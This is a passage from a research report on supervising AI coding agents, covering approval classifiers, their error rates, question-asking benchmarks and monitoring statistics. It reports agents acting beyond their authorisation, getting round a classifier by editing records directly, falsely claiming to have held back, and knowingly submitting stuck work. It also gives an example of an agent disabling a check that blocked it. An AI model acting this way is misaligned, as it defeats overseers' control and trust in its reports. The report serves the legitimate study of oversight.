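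In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action, and any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The limit counts blocked actions regardless of how dangerous they are. A single blocked attempt to send out customer data therefore only triggers a notification, while three blocked attempts in a row to use a harmless internal server trigger a request for approval. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so many of these requests are probably false alarms.

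### Published error rates

Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions, using an earlier classifier model than the current default.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

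The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite shared history.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday supervision and also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also be more likely to miss.

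Later results are better, although they come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in the comparison with 1,053 paid testers. In adversarial tests, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither figure measures how well auto mode handles the ambiguous requests that led to most of the misses in the set of 52.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar classifier called Auto-review. The classifier can open project files before deciding, so it could inspect a script the agent wants to run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own sessions and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same case several times, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has an unclear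 policy.

Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. The agent often finds a safer route after a block, so many blocks never reach a person. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions the system misses. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the 4% includes correct blocks and counts only actions that reached the classifier.

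Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions for one team at the payroll company Gusto. That is similar to Cursor's 7%, but Gusto's figure includes sessions where the agent worked around the block without involving the user.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 and found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they identify the target, how many items they could cover and how important the affected system is. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when somebody else has a job with a very similar name. A fixed policy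 determines which items the agent may touch.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or about 20%.

This is partly because auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record directly, and edits in that folder skip review. These edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the misses. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it (70%), so reviewing every edit would not have been enough.

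The rest of the gap with Anthropic's 17% comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected cases in which someone had noticed an agent overstepping during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier often could not tell them apart because it did not receive the results of the agent's searches. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not consider it a contradiction. Neither percentage is a general miss rate. A supervisor should expect a result closer to Anthropic's if the agents mostly work on clearly separated projects, and closer to that of Ji and colleagues if the supervisor gives vague instructions about shared systems.

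The benchmark does not show how many of the 115 misses would have been serious, but the classifier's miss rate was lower on high-impact systems (75%) than on low-impact ones (88%). Its false alarm rate was higher, at 35% compared with 9%. The classifier was more cautious on high-impact systems, but not much better at telling which actions the user had authorised.

Anthropic has since moved auto mode's default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added rules for some of the situations in the benchmark, such as a command on a shared computing cluster that affects more than the job the user named. The classifier also receives information on whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. These changes could reduce the 70% miss rate on reviewed actions. They do less to prevent the other 51 misses, because the classifier still doesn't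 review ordinary edits in the working folder. A company that keeps live configuration or job records in such a folder should protect those files separately.

### Checking what a command does

Another way to give a reviewer more information is to run the command first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that saves the state of the sandbox, runs the command, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

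In one test, Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of 102 tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of these. Systems that judged the text tended to block both versions or neither. The comparison ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so it does not measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

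Caper can only undo what happens inside the sandbox. It cannot recall an email or restore a table on a remote database server, so it disables network access while the command runs. The company could use Caper to test the database job on a copy, which would reveal that the agent deletes the invoice table, but someone would still have to know that the accountants need that table.

### Why most exceptions are false alarms

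False alarms outnumbered catches in the earlier examples because harmful actions are rare, and a more accurate trigger has the same problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a trigger flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The supervisor gets nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged actions are harmful.

The table shows the effect of improving the trigger and the results auto mode's published rates would give for the same 10,000 actions. It uses the miss rates from the 52 overeager actions.

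| Trigger | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of exceptions that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% caught, 1% false alarms | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

Catching every harmful action barely changes the supervisor's workload, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces the exceptions from 109 to 19. This is a good reason for auto mode's second stage, which removes about 810 false alarms but misses one more harmful action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed action could do, and for a live database it might not be.

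Auto mode also sends its refusals to the agent first, so the supervisor would not have to deal with all 48 exceptions. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. The classifier can therefore be fairly cautious, but the agent, rather than a person, decides what to do after most blocks.

Reviewing only the riskier types of action also reduces false alarms. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are deletions, and these include eight of the 10 harmful actions. If the original trigger reviews only deletions, it raises about 12 exceptions, of which seven are real. The supervisor's workload falls by almost 90%, but the other two harmful actions go ahead unchecked. Auto mode makes the same kind of tradeoff when it skips edits in the working folder, and AmPermBench shows how much harm can be missed when the skipped group contains more than the designer expected. A company should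 therefore review a random sample of the actions that skip its triggers. Sampling single actions can still miss harm that arises only from a sequence of permitted actions.

### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to override the system and stop it safely, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Many coding agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

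The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 mostly leaves it to companies to decide which actions need approval. Its one specific requirement concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety, is more relevant to supervising agents because it calls for matching human review to an action's risk and reversibility. For auto mode, Anthropic similarly recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

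For the database job, the company could let the agent read and count rows freely, and let a classifier decide whether it may merge duplicates, as long as the agent keeps a copy of the originals. If the agent tries to delete a table that has no backup, a fixed rule should send the decision to the supervisor, even if the classifier would have allowed it. The company should prohibit the agent from sending customer records to an unapproved address.

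## When the agent should stop and ask

An agent can raise an exception itself by stopping to ask the supervisor. It often has information that an outside trigger lacks. In the database job, the agent has listed the tables and seen that one holds invoices, but a classifier like auto mode's does not receive those results. The agent can also ask before it acts, when there is still time to save the table.

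An agent decides whether to ask a question with the same judgment that produces its mistakes. If it takes "clean up" to cover any table that nobody has changed for two years, deleting the invoices looks like a correct step, and it has no reason to ask. An agent may also run into a problem and leave it out of its report.

### Conformal prediction

One way to decide when an agent should ask is to check its confidence against past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) with KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one the person means.

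KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. It works as follows:

1. The developers collect *N* past situations, label the correct next step in each, and choose an acceptable error rate, *ε*.
2. For each past situation, they record 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the correct step. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
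3. In a new situation, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
4. The software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a company has 19 labelled decisions from earlier database jobs and accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so *q* is the second largest of the 19 numbers. If the model's two lowest probabilities for a correct step were 0.08 and 0.20, then *q* is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the threshold is 0.20. The agent then reaches the invoice table and assigns a probability of 0.62 to deleting it, 0.27 to archiving it and 0.07 to leaving it alone. Deleting and archiving both pass the threshold, so the agent asks. If it had assigned 0.85 to deleting and 0.09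 to archiving, only deleting would have passed, and the agent would have deleted the table without asking.

### What the guarantee covers

In this example, the set will contain the correct step in at least 90% of new cases on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues found that, with a target of 85%, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with one of Google's language models and in 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

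The true rate can differ from the average, depending on which past cases the company happens to collect. With 19 cases, there is about a 1% chance that the true rate is below 70%. With 400 cases, the number Ren and colleagues used, there is about a 1% chance that it is below 86%. They also adjusted the threshold so that their target would hold with 99% probability.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the least confident correct step in each past sequence, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the robot completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, which would be a lot of work for someone supervising an agent.

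The guarantee also depends on conditions that an agent's work can easily break. New cases must resemble past ones, so decisions from test databases may be a poor guide to a live accounting system. The person must answer correctly, which amounts to assuming that *h* is 1. The text given to the model must describe the situation fully, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

Even when these conditions hold, every error counts equally toward the guarantee. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, an agent could get every harmful one wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time. A company that wants a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 labelled cases. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so every option stays in the set and the agent asks every time. Calibrating separately on deletions would help, but only if the company has enough examples of deletions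 that were hard to judge.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Claude Code and similar products let the model decide when to ask questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested that decision on 300 programming and database tasks. They introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each task. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a language model playing the human, which answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

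The table shows the results for the 150 database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

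On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. Success rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in about one attempt in seven. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of how well the models ask, though it is still poor.

Asking everything at the start would not solve this. With only the task description and no access to the database, Claude found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%, because most became apparent only after work had begun.

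Every task in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask a question, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would proceed with a clear task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents proceed when they should and stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was clear, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. To pass a pair, an agent had to do the first task and refuse or ask about the second. An agent acting at random would pass at most 25% of pairs. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models handled 81% of the clear tasks correctly and 59% of the others.

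Under the expected-value rule, an agent should stop at a lower chance of harm when the possible loss is larger. But the models were no more careful when a mistake would change something, stopping correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Many failures also had little to do with missing information. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool result.

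*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar indifference to risk. The study gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 routine operations tasks, with approval prompts turned off, and varied how clearly each instruction described the action, its target and how far a mistake could spread. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They acted almost as often when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system. Many of the instructions were vague by design, so these error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work.

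### Missing goals and missing restrictions

Agents seem to ask mainly when they cannot continue, which doesn't help with a case like the invoices. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared complete instructions for 48 tasks with versions in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were missing or vague. It tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

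When the goal wasn't stated, agents finished only 14% of tasks, and many stopped to ask what the user wanted. Nobody answered during the test, but Huang and colleagues used the same agent's results with complete instructions to estimate that answers would have raised the share of tasks done properly from 12.5% to 36.6%.

When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a restriction. Answers to the few questions they asked would have raised the share of tasks done properly from zero to only 3.2%. It is unfair to expect an agent to obey a rule it has no sign of, so the zero is a poor measure of how careful these agents are. But the company in the database example never mentioned the tax audit either, so it should not rely on the agent to ask about an unwritten restriction.

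The harness greatly affected how often agents asked. When instructions were incomplete, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A company may be able to get agents to ask more often by changing the harness instead of the model.

Asking more questions helps only if the agent asks about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left requirements unsaid. On tasks that asked for information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

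Agents may also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. On average, their first questions came 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking which tables to keep halfway through a job does little good if the agent has already deleted one.

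### Questions in everyday use

The clearest field evidence is from Anthropic's autonomy study, where Claude Code asked for clarification more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent might ask more often without being any better at recognising when it is wrong.

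Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to get missing credentials or access (12%) and to seek approval or confirmation (11%). Most of these stops help the agent do the task well, and only the last group was directly about permission. The percentages leave out harmful actions that the agent took without stopping.

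Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, may also affect the numbers.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

Supervisors can't always tell whether or why an agent stopped. Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where they should have held back. In 17.8% of runs, the agent didn't take the critical action but also didn't clearly refuse or ask a question. This does no immediate damage, but the supervisor may believe that the job is finished. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. This is worse than just taking the action, because the false claim gives the supervisor a reason not to check.

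An agent can also recognise an obstacle and carry on. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures in their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

An agent's final report can leave out problems, so companies should compare it with the harness's record of actions and results. That record would show a failed command, or a deletion that the agent denied making.

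### Too many questions or too few

A question takes the supervisor's time whether or not it is useful. If each one costs the company $5 and 54% address a real gap, as Claude's did on the database tasks in HiL-Bench, the company pays about $9 per useful question. At the 24% rate in *PersonaCUABench*, it pays about $21. Either amount is small compared with the loss of the invoices, but too much to pay for help choosing between two file names.

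*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, found that requiring a clarification phase uncovered more of the missing information and raised task success, but a smaller share of the questions were necessary. Training may work better than a compulsory phase. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed missing information and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model identified more of the missing information and asked fewer useless questions, and the improvement carried over between database and programming tasks.

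An agent can also avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show how the value of another search falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds 30% of the time. The next search has a 17% chance of success after one failure and an 8% chance after two, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. If the agent has other work to do, it may be better to ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

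Asking questions also carries risks. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and agents scored about half as well in those runs. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still contains problems. A supervisor who has just answered five questions about duplicate customers might therefore be less likely to check which tables the agent deleted.

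When a choice is easy to reverse, the agent can usually make a reasonable assumption and state it in its report. When an action is serious and irreversible, asking too few questions does much more harm than asking too many, and the tests provide little evidence that agents adjust for this on their own. The company should decide in advance which of those actions the agent must ask about, however confident it is.

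## Whether to step in early or late

If an agent doesn't ask for input, the supervisor has to choose when to step in. An odd action early in a run may be a weak reason to stop the agent, but by the time there is a strong reason, the agent may already have done damage.

### An experiment in air traffic control

Dekker and Woods studied this problem in a form of air traffic control that did not exist yet. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, leaving controllers to handle only exceptions. Dekker and Woods brought four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher into a laboratory, gave them handbook pages for the future rules, and asked them to solve a series of incidents together. The participants worked from a still radar image that they could draw on. The researchers set no hard time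 limit because they wanted to hear as many solutions as possible.

In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports had failed too, just after the crew announced a climb. The controllers could not agree on what it would do next. One expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to continue to its destination and circle there until its scheduled arrival.

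They could not decide how to intervene either. One controller wanted to take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would overwhelm the controller with messages. Directing only the leading aircraft could make matters worse, since nobody knew what the ones behind would do. Even a general warning seemed of little use when the silent aircraft could be going anywhere. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

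Dekker and Woods call the choice between stepping in early and stepping in late a double bind. Early on, air traffic controllers don't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many, which slows traffic and is hard to justify to the pilots. Later they know which aircraft to direct, but they have little time left and are taking over a situation that is already getting worse. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to set its threshold. Experience may not remove it either. A close call makes controllers step in earlier, but a successful early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was necessary, so they may gradually go back to waiting.

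The study had four controllers discuss a still image, so it can't show how often controllers would step in too late in practice. It is better evidence of why the decision is hard. The other incidents in the series, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, led to the same conflict.

Unlike these controllers, who can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, a supervisor of AI agents can usually halt an agent before knowing exactly what is wrong. That makes early intervention much less disruptive, although stopping a job halfway through a change may leave a database inconsistent.

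### Adding up weak evidence

Many triggers check one action at a time. OpenAI argues that this is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because checking each action separately can miss where the whole run is heading.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, combines weak evidence from successive observations. For each new observation, the tester divides the probability of seeing it if something is wrong by the probability of seeing it if all is well. The tester multiplies these ratios together to get a running score. The test ends with an alarm if the score reaches an upper limit, or with a verdict that all is well if it falls to a lower one.

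The limits depend on which errors the tester will accept. To raise a false alarm in about 1% of good runs and miss about 10% of bad ones, the upper limit is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, and the lower limit is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1. Suppose the agent cleaning up the customer database takes these four actions:

| Action | Ratio | Running score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opens a settings file that the task did not mention | 5 | 5 |
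| Merges two duplicate records | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Retries a refused command in a different form | 4 | 18 |
| Turns off a check that was blocking the merge | 6 | 108 |

The first action is five times as common in bad runs as in good ones, which is a weak reason to stop the agent. No single action has a ratio near the limit of 90, but the combined ratio exceeds it.

Wald's test works best if a run is either good or bad from the start, but an agent may work well for an hour and then go wrong. If ten routine actions, each with a ratio of 0.9, had come first, the same four actions would have raised the score to only 38. If 22 had come first, the test would have ended before those four actions, with the conclusion that the run was good.

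The British statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that avoids this problem. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, because it adds the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Page's score never falls below its starting point, here 1, so a good record can't cancel out evidence of a later change. The four actions would raise the score to 108 no matter how many routine actions came before.

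The disadvantage is more false alarms, since the score starts over whenever it returns to 1. A limit of 90 guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 90 actions apart on average. A limit of 1,000 would guarantee an average of at least 1,000 actions, but the four actions in the table would not raise the score that high.

Both methods also assume that each observation is independent evidence. An agent that retries a refused command four times, with a ratio of 4 each time, gets a score of 256, although all four attempts may have the same innocent cause. Most companies have too few records of bad runs to estimate the ratios well, so they would have to start with guesses. Adding up evidence also doesn't help in a case like the invoice table, where the company wanted every step before the deletion.

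### When time to undo the harm is running out

Waiting for a higher score makes sense only while the supervisor can still prevent the harm. Suppose there is a chance *r* that the harm will become irreversible before the supervisor next looks. In the terms of the expected-value rule, waiting adds an average loss of *p* × *h* × *r* × *L*. It can save at most *c*, the cost of an interruption that turns out to be unnecessary. The supervisor should therefore stop the agent now if

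*p* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The table applies this to a $5 check, a possible loss of $50,000 and a supervisor who recognises 17% of harmful actions. The last column converts the threshold into a score for Wald's test, assuming that one run in 1,000 goes wrong.

| Chance that the harm becomes irreversible before the next look | Chance of harm that justifies stopping now | Score needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
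| 1% | 1 in 17 | 62 |
| 10% | 1 in 170 | 6 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,700 | Below 1 |

In the earlier example, the supervisor could wait until the fourth action if the chance of losing the opportunity is 1%, but should stop the agent at the third if it is 10%. When the next action is certain to be irreversible, a check is worthwhile even if nothing has looked suspicious, which supports a fixed rule requiring approval for irreversible actions.

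These thresholds make supervisors wait slightly too long, because waiting doesn't always prevent all the losses an interruption causes. A company can also give its supervisors more time. If its database keeps deleted tables for 30 days, *r* stays low for most of the month, so the supervisor can wait for better evidence.

### How often to check a long task

A supervisor can also check at planned points, whether or not anything looks wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for choosing those points. They first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking travel and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. One of the agents let people take control during a run, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

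When the agent made a mistake, people usually responded in four steps:

1. They confirmed whether the final result was what they wanted.
2. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
4. They waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards.

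In three trials with a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but never found the first error. They had overlooked it because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Zhou and colleagues turned these steps into a model that minimises the expected time to finish a task correctly. Each step has a probability of being right, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The expected time from *i* to the end of the task is the sum of:

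- the time to confirm step *j*;
- the chance that every step up to *j* is right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from *j*;
- for each step *m* where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correct *m*, redo *m* to *j*, and finish the task from the last correct step.

If each step is right with probability *q*, the chance that the first error after step *i* comes at step *m* is *q*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − *q*). A computer works backwards from the end of the task to find the best step to check next from each starting point.

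The shopping task in their later experiment shows how much time an extra check can save. It had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right and taking 20 seconds to redo. A single check at the end has a 66% chance of finding an error, and the agent spends an average of 68 seconds repeating work, assuming it gets the steps right the second time. Adding a check after step four reduces this to 44 seconds. The extra check saves time overall if it takes less than 24 seconds, even without counting the time saved on diagnosis.

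In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and the cooking game. They did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. An extra trial had no error, so that people would not always expect one. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but by only 2% when it came in the middle, and they increased task time by 4.5% when it came late. A supervisor with time for only one check during a run should therefore make it fairly early, before a misunderstanding about the task has spoiled much work.

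People were less reliable at judging when to check. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and would need few checks, although agents often failed at it.

The experiment did not compare the model's schedule with evenly spaced checks, so some of the benefit might come from having any checks before the end. Its agents also made mistakes in 7% to 12.5% of steps. A more reliable agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right has a 90% chance of completing 100 actions without an error, so saving time would be a weak reason to interrupt it.

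More importantly, the model counts only time. It treats a wrong deletion as something the agent can redo, like choosing the wrong item in a shop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include losses other than time and require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the database job, a sensible place for a check is after the agent lists what it plans to delete and before it deletes anything.

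### Why people wait longer than language models

Language models increasingly monitor other models, and they may step in at different moments than a person would. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in the role of teacher. The student was a small language model whose reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send a message, but could send only one message per problem.

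The human comparison used 30 brain teasers, with 25 people attempting six each. Four language models judged the same reasoning.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |

The models could be more selective when they had more information. Once they could see all of the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, they never stepped in on brain teasers the student had solved. People still stepped in on those 40% of the time, sometimes just to praise the student.

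Stepping in early also did some harm. Across 1,500 coding, mathematics and brain teaser problems, 25.5% of the models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, but 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. With full information, only 1.2% did so. When Teo and colleagues told the models to step in only if truly necessary, their behavior was broadly similar. A company that uses a language model to monitor its agents should test how early the model interrupts, because an instruction to be patient may not be enough.

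The study is much weaker evidence about when a person should interrupt an agent. A teacher has a reason to let a student struggle, because the student may learn from it. A wrong answer to a brain teaser also does no damage, but if a supervisor waited until an agent was 74% of the way through the database job, the invoices might already be gone. The student failed 24 of the 30 brain teasers, whereas harmful actions by agents are rare. Teachers who can send only one message also have a reason to save it.

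### Stopping is faster than catching up

A supervisor who steps in late may also need time to work out what has happened. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get this time and must act on minimal information.

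Endsley and Kiris tested a similar problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Participants understood the situation better when they kept some control over the decisions than when the system was fully automatic. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the poorer understanding was probably caused mainly by the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching.

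Frequent checks can reduce the time a supervisor needs to catch up. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, each check on the model's schedule took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

Catching up also raises *c*. If a supervisor paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to catch up, a $5 check costs $15, and the threshold for a $50,000 loss rises from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 570. So a supervisor who has been away has a financial reason to interrupt less often, even though they know less about how well the run is going.

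A supervisor can stop the agent before catching up, and the stop can be fast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It also halts the output if the control system fails.

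Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that in a September incident OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take seven actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in 2.5 hours. For a company in that position, a faster decision would prevent far more actions than a faster stop.

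A time limit on investigating alerts can speed up the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a limit for the company's most serious alerts. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every five seconds can still take 360 actions in that time, so a supervisor whose agent is working on a live database may need to pause it immediately and investigate afterwards.

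Pausing first is a good default when the agent can resume without losing much. If the agent is halfway through a change to a live system, the harness should bring the work to a safe stopping point before pausing, for example by reversing an incomplete database update. A pause may also fail to cancel a command the agent has already sent to another server, such as a command to delete the invoice table.

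## Why supervisors stop noticing dangerous requests

Pausing an agent gives the supervisor time to check its next action, but the supervisor still has to recognise the danger. In the expected-value rule, *h* is the chance that they do. In the largest test with a coding agent's approval requests, *h* started low and fell as people answered more requests.

### Anthropic's experiment

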